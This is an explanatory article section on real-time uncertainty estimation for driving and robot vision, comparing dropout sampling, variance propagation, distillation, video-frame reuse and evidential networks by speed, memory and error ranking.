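On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. They cover a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek. The alert's color and sound matter because even a perfectly timed alarm fails if the driver doesn't notice it. The engineering analysis was still open in late July.

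Nothing in these reports shows that Tesla's detection system uses Bayesian methods, so the investigation isn't evidence for or against those methods. The system's task is closer to the check for ungradable photographs in the Thai eye clinics, since it has to detect when a camera's view is impaired. A driving network's uncertainty might rise in the same conditions, but glare can hide a vehicle so that every sampled network predicts a clear road.

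## Estimating uncertainty in a single pass for real-time use

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds to process each one. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos*, timed Bayesian SegNet, the dropout network for labelling road scenes, on a GTX 1080 graphics card. One pass took 0.04 seconds, already slightly too long, and 50 passes took 2.00 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres. Kahn and colleagues had cut their 50 networks to 5 on real robots because running 50 was too slow for real-time use.

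Sampling can be faster than this on a graphics processor, which can run several passes in parallel because they don't depend on each other. This shortens the delay only while the processor has idle capacity. The total arithmetic stays the same, and the memory for intermediate results grows with the number of passes. On a single CPU, $m$ passes take about $m$ times as long as one (Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder, *Dropout Distillation*, 2016).

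Software can also run everything before the first dropout layer just once, because the result is the same in every pass. If those layers account for 90% of the computation, 50 passes take as much computation as $0.9+50\times0.1=5.9$ full ones. The saving is small in networks with dropout throughout and large if dropout acts only near the end, though all passes then share the same features.

### Calculating the spread instead of sampling it

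*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) replaces the repeated passes with a single pass. The method treats dropout as noise and calculates how much of it reaches the output, much as physicists do with measurement errors. It computes a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ for every unit, layer by layer.

Dropout with rate $p$ normally multiplies the surviving units by $1/(1-p)$. This rescaling keeps the mean at $m$, while the variance grows to

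$$v'=v+\frac{p}{1-p}\,(m^2+v)$$

Before the first dropout layer, $v$ is zero. A linear layer with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$ then gives

$$\mu=\sum_i w_i m_i+b,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_i w_i^2 v_i'$$

where the formula for $\sigma^2$ assumes that the inputs vary independently. For a ReLU, the calculation assumes that its input follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, both taken at $\mu/\sigma$, the output has

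$$m_{\text{out}}=\mu\,\Phi+\sigma\,\phi,\qquad v_{\text{out}}=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi+\mu\sigma\,\phi-m_{\text{out}}^2$$

(The paper states the dropout variance for networks without rescaling. Its ReLU formulas also contain two misprints, a minus sign that should be a plus and a $\sigma$ that should be $\sigma^2$.)

For example, suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a dropout rate of 0.5. Rescaling doubles any input that is kept, so the weighted sum is 0 if neither input is kept, 1 if only the first is, −4 if only the second is, and −3 if both are. These sums are equally likely, so their mean is −1.5 and their variance is 4.25. The formulas give exactly the same results. Dropout gives the inputs variances of 1 and 4, so the variance of the sum is $0.25\times1+1\times4=4.25$.

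The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so its output has an exact mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.19. The Gaussian formula gives a mean of 0.28, which is close, but a variance of 0.49, which is 2.6 times too large. The variance is too large because a normal distribution allows for sums well above 1, which cannot occur here. This error shrinks when a unit adds up many inputs of similar size, since their sum is closer to normal. A cruder method treats the ReLU as a straight line around its mean input. The ReLU is flat at −1.5, so this method would give a variance of zero.

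### Units that vary together

Ignoring correlations causes larger errors in a deep network, because each layer's incorrect variances are used to compute the next layer's. Two units that depend on the same dropped input are correlated. If they are perfectly correlated and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4 and their difference a variance of 0, but the formula gives 2 for both. For the sum of ten such units, the true variance is 100 and the formula gives 10.

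Tracking the correlations takes one number for every pair of units. For a layer with a million units, that is a trillion numbers, or about 4 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Postels and colleagues therefore tracked them only in small networks and ignored them for images. When Bayesian SegNet had dropout in its middle layers, far from the output, the calculated variance was much too low. It differed from the variance sampled over 50 passes by an average of 93.7% of the mean sampled variance. If it was too low at every pixel, it averaged only about a sixteenth of the sampled variance.

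The ranking of pixels by uncertainty held up much better. The share of misclassified pixels rose with uncertainty in a similar way for both methods, so a car could use the calculated scores to flag pixels, with a threshold set for those scores. But a robot that sets its speed by the size of the score would drive too fast.

On small tables of numerical data, propagation with correlations took 0.06 seconds, while 10,000 dropout passes took 3 to 5 seconds. Few applications need that many passes, though, and on the Boston Housing dataset, dropout sampling was faster up to about 175 passes.

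### Variance propagation in newer networks

Many current networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's values to a standard spread. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for these layers that accounts for the variance of the incoming values. The method combines this formula with exact formulas for the activation functions under the Gaussian assumption, and adds correction factors at key layers, fitted on held-out data. The networks learned a distribution over weights by variational inference, not dropout.

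One pass with this method takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass and uses roughly twice the memory. The table shows the percentage of cases each method can keep while its error rate stays below 1%.

| Test | One pass with average weights | 2 samples | 4 samples | Variance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday photographs | 52.8 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet, everyday photographs | 23.7 | 22.2 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
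| NLVR2, statements about pairs of photographs | 17.1 | 19.9 | 21.8 | 23.5 |

Propagation did at least as well as four samples in less time. But on ImageNet, one ordinary pass did practically as well with about a third of the computation. The comparison also used at most four samples, whereas many dropout studies use 30 to 100.

The better formulas improved the ranking only with a correction factor at each key layer. Averaged over six tests, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.062 with these factors, 0.065 with a single correction at the output, and 0.064 with an older method that uses straight-line approximations. Relying on the factors is a concern for cars on new roads, because *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) warns that corrections fitted after training can fail under even a mild shift in the data. Wieczorek and colleagues leave the detection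 of unfamiliar data to future work.

### Training one network to imitate many

In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a slower "teacher". Rota Bulò and colleagues trained students to match a dropout network's average output across passes. At each step, the teacher processes an image once with a random set of units switched off, and the student's output moves slightly towards the teacher's. Over many steps, it settles on the average. If the teacher outputs 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the student minimises its squared error by outputting 0.5. The procedure needs no labels, so a company could use recordings from its own cameras.

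A student network trained only on the average of the passes' predictions can't learn whether the passes disagreed, so it can estimate predictive entropy but not mutual information. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) makes the same point about ensembles, and reports that students trained on the whole distribution of predictions detected errors and unfamiliar inputs better than students trained on the average.

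*Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to dropout. For each pixel and class, the student outputs a mean raw score and the logarithm of its variance. The teacher supplies five sampled scores per training image. The student trains with the loss that Kendall and Gal used to learn input noise, but with these samples in place of the true answer, so it learns how widely they spread. It also trains on the true labels. In use, the software runs the student once and draws 50 sets of scores from its output, which takes almost no time.

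The ranking error in the next table is the area between two curves. Both show the error that remains as the most uncertain pixels are removed, one using the network's uncertainty ranking and the other a perfect ranking. A lower value means the network's ranking is closer to perfect.

| Measure | Dropout, 50 passes | Student of the average | Student of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid road scenes, ranking error | 0.0147 | 0.0259 | 0.0160 |
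| CamVid, time per image | 1.6 s | 0.078 s | 0.078 s |
| Pascal VOC photographs, ranking error | 0.0435 | 0.0486 | 0.0382 |
| Pascal VOC, time per image | 0.51 s | 0.028 s | 0.028 s |

Learning the spread clearly helped. The student ranked errors better than its teacher on everyday photographs but slightly worse on road scenes, so the abstract's claim of improved uncertainty is only partly supported. The student takes 0.078 seconds per image, or only about 13 frames per second. The paper doesn't name the hardware, so a faster processor might make it fast enough for real-time use.

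A student can easily become overconfident if it is trained only on the teacher's training images. The teacher has already fitted those images, so its predictions vary less between passes on them than on new images, and the student learns too small a spread. Shen and colleagues counter this by randomly changing the colours and brightness of the student's images. Without these changes, the ranking error on CamVid rose from 0.0160 to 0.0219.

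In *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, Gurau, Bewley and Posner report that their distilled network's calibration was competitive with that of 100 dropout passes on CIFAR-10, but they did not measure error ranking.

### Reusing earlier video frames

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so Huang and colleagues run one dropout pass per frame and combine it with earlier results. A second network estimates optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, and the software uses it to shift the old predictions into their new positions. With $O_t$ for the new pass and $\tilde P_{t-1}$ for the shifted old average, the new average is

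$$P_t=\alpha\,O_t+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde P_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and a motionless scene, this average is about as steady as an average over nine independent passes. But the latest frame counts for only a fifth of it, which is dangerous if a child has just stepped into the road. The improved version therefore raises $\alpha$ to 0.7 wherever the shifted old frame doesn't match the new one. The average there is only about as steady as one over two passes, so the fastest-changing parts of the scene get the noisiest uncertainty estimates.

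Reuse cut the time per frame from 2.00 to 0.18 seconds on the GTX 1080. Optical flow took 0.13 seconds of this, and the car could run four ordinary dropout passes in about the same time. For a larger segmentation network, the abstract claims a tenfold speed-up over five passes, but the reported times of 1.17 and 0.37 seconds give only about a threefold speed-up.

Dropout with 50 passes ranked pixels slightly better than reuse did at almost every threshold. Huang and colleagues also ranked whole frames by uncertainty and compared that ranking with one by actual error rate, using a measure that equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. With entropy, reuse scored 0.662 and 50 passes scored 0.647. With mutual information, reuse did worse (0.620 compared with 0.671), probably because changes in the scene also look like disagreement between passes.

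### Evidential networks

An evidential network learns to output the parameters of a distribution over possible answers, rather than approximating dropout. These parameters include how much confidence the training data justify. *ELLIPSE* uses such a network to guide a Boston Dynamics Spot robot up stairs. From one lidar scan, the network predicts five points for the robot to walk through and an uncertainty region around each. It runs at more than 10 scans per second on an onboard computer with 16 GB of memory.

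On four unfamiliar staircases, the robot needed one human intervention, compared with eight for a version trained without artificially shifted viewpoints. The planner did not use uncertainty in this test, so the improvement came from better predictions. Another test evaluated the uncertainty itself by measuring how often regions meant to contain the correct point 90% of the time actually did. Including shifted viewpoints in training and calibration raised this figure from 49–73%, depending on the point, to 84–92%.

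The uncertainty estimate was therefore not enough on its own even on new staircases, a fairly mild change. Without the shifted viewpoints, the robot hit a handrail even when its planner took uncertainty into account, because the network assigned low uncertainty to incorrect points. *ELLIPSE* cites earlier work suggesting that evidential uncertainty may be more like a guess at the size of the error, learned from familiar data. The study rules out dropout and ensembles because of their delay but doesn't test either, so it can't show which method would have given better warnings.

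### Speed, memory and ranking

These methods ran on different tasks and machines, so their times are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Time | Hardware | Additional memory | Error ranking compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance propagation, 2019 | 0.06 s, compared with 3–5 s for 10,000 passes | Not named | One variance per unit, or one number per pair of units | Similar on road scenes |
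| Variance propagation, 2026 | 2–3 ordinary passes | Relative times only | About double | As good as 4 samples or better |
| Student of the spread | 0.078 s, compared with 1.6 s for 50 passes | Not named | Little | Slightly worse on road scenes, better on photographs |
| Reuse of video frames | 0.18 s, compared with 2.00 s for 50 passes | GTX 1080 | Optical-flow network and previous results | Slightly worse for pixels, mixed for frames |
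| Evidential network | Over 10 scans per second | Onboard computer, 16 GB | Little | Not compared |

For a new system, distillation seems the most practical of the methods that imitate dropout, because the distilled network runs almost as fast as an ordinary one. Variance propagation suits a developer who already has a trained Bayesian network and can't train another. Either method should first outperform the entropy of a single ordinary pass, which takes no extra time and performed nearly as well as variance propagation on ImageNet.

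### Fast scores on unfamiliar inputs

Variance propagation misses the same errors as dropout sampling, because even an exact calculation gives a low variance where the sampled networks agree on a wrong answer. Reusing frames doesn't help either, because if every pass fails to detect an object, ten frames of it only make the wrong answer look more consistent.

When Postels and colleagues trained Bayesian SegNet without pedestrians and cyclists, average uncertainty rose most for those two classes. However, this version had dropout only before the final layer, where the calculation is most accurate. The result also doesn't show how many pedestrians a fixed threshold would have flagged.

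A distilled student is harder to predict because it learns the teacher's spread on the training images and has to extrapolate everywhere else. It may be more or less certain than the teacher. The student extrapolated well in one test by Shen and colleagues, where its uncertainty rose more than the teacher's for pedestrians and cyclists that were missing from training. Both networks did poorly when moved from CamVid to Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, but the student did better than the teacher on every measure.

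They suspect that the teacher's varied answers taught the student to be less confident. Another possible reason is that the altered colours prepared the student for different cameras. The researchers showed that the same alterations didn't improve the teacher's uncertainty on familiar images, but that doesn't rule out a benefit on Cityscapes.

*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) also found that distilled networks stayed uncertain on unfamiliar images. Students trained on CIFAR-100 had an average entropy of 2.07 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 2.09 for their teachers. But these students were lightweight ensembles, so the result may not hold for a single network. Neither study shows that an uncertainty threshold set on familiar images would still work on unfamiliar ones.

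Other single-pass methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (a later study led by Postels) found that these methods detect unfamiliar data well and also work for segmentation, but are poorly calibrated when the data change gradually. For example, a car using such a method might detect that a scene is completely unfamiliar but misjudge its risk of error in light fog.

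Developers can check a fast score on recorded drives, where time doesn't matter. They could run 50 dropout passes on the same frames to see where the fast score differs from the dropout score, without needing any labels. To find errors that both methods miss, people would still have to label some of the frames where both scores indicate low uncertainty.
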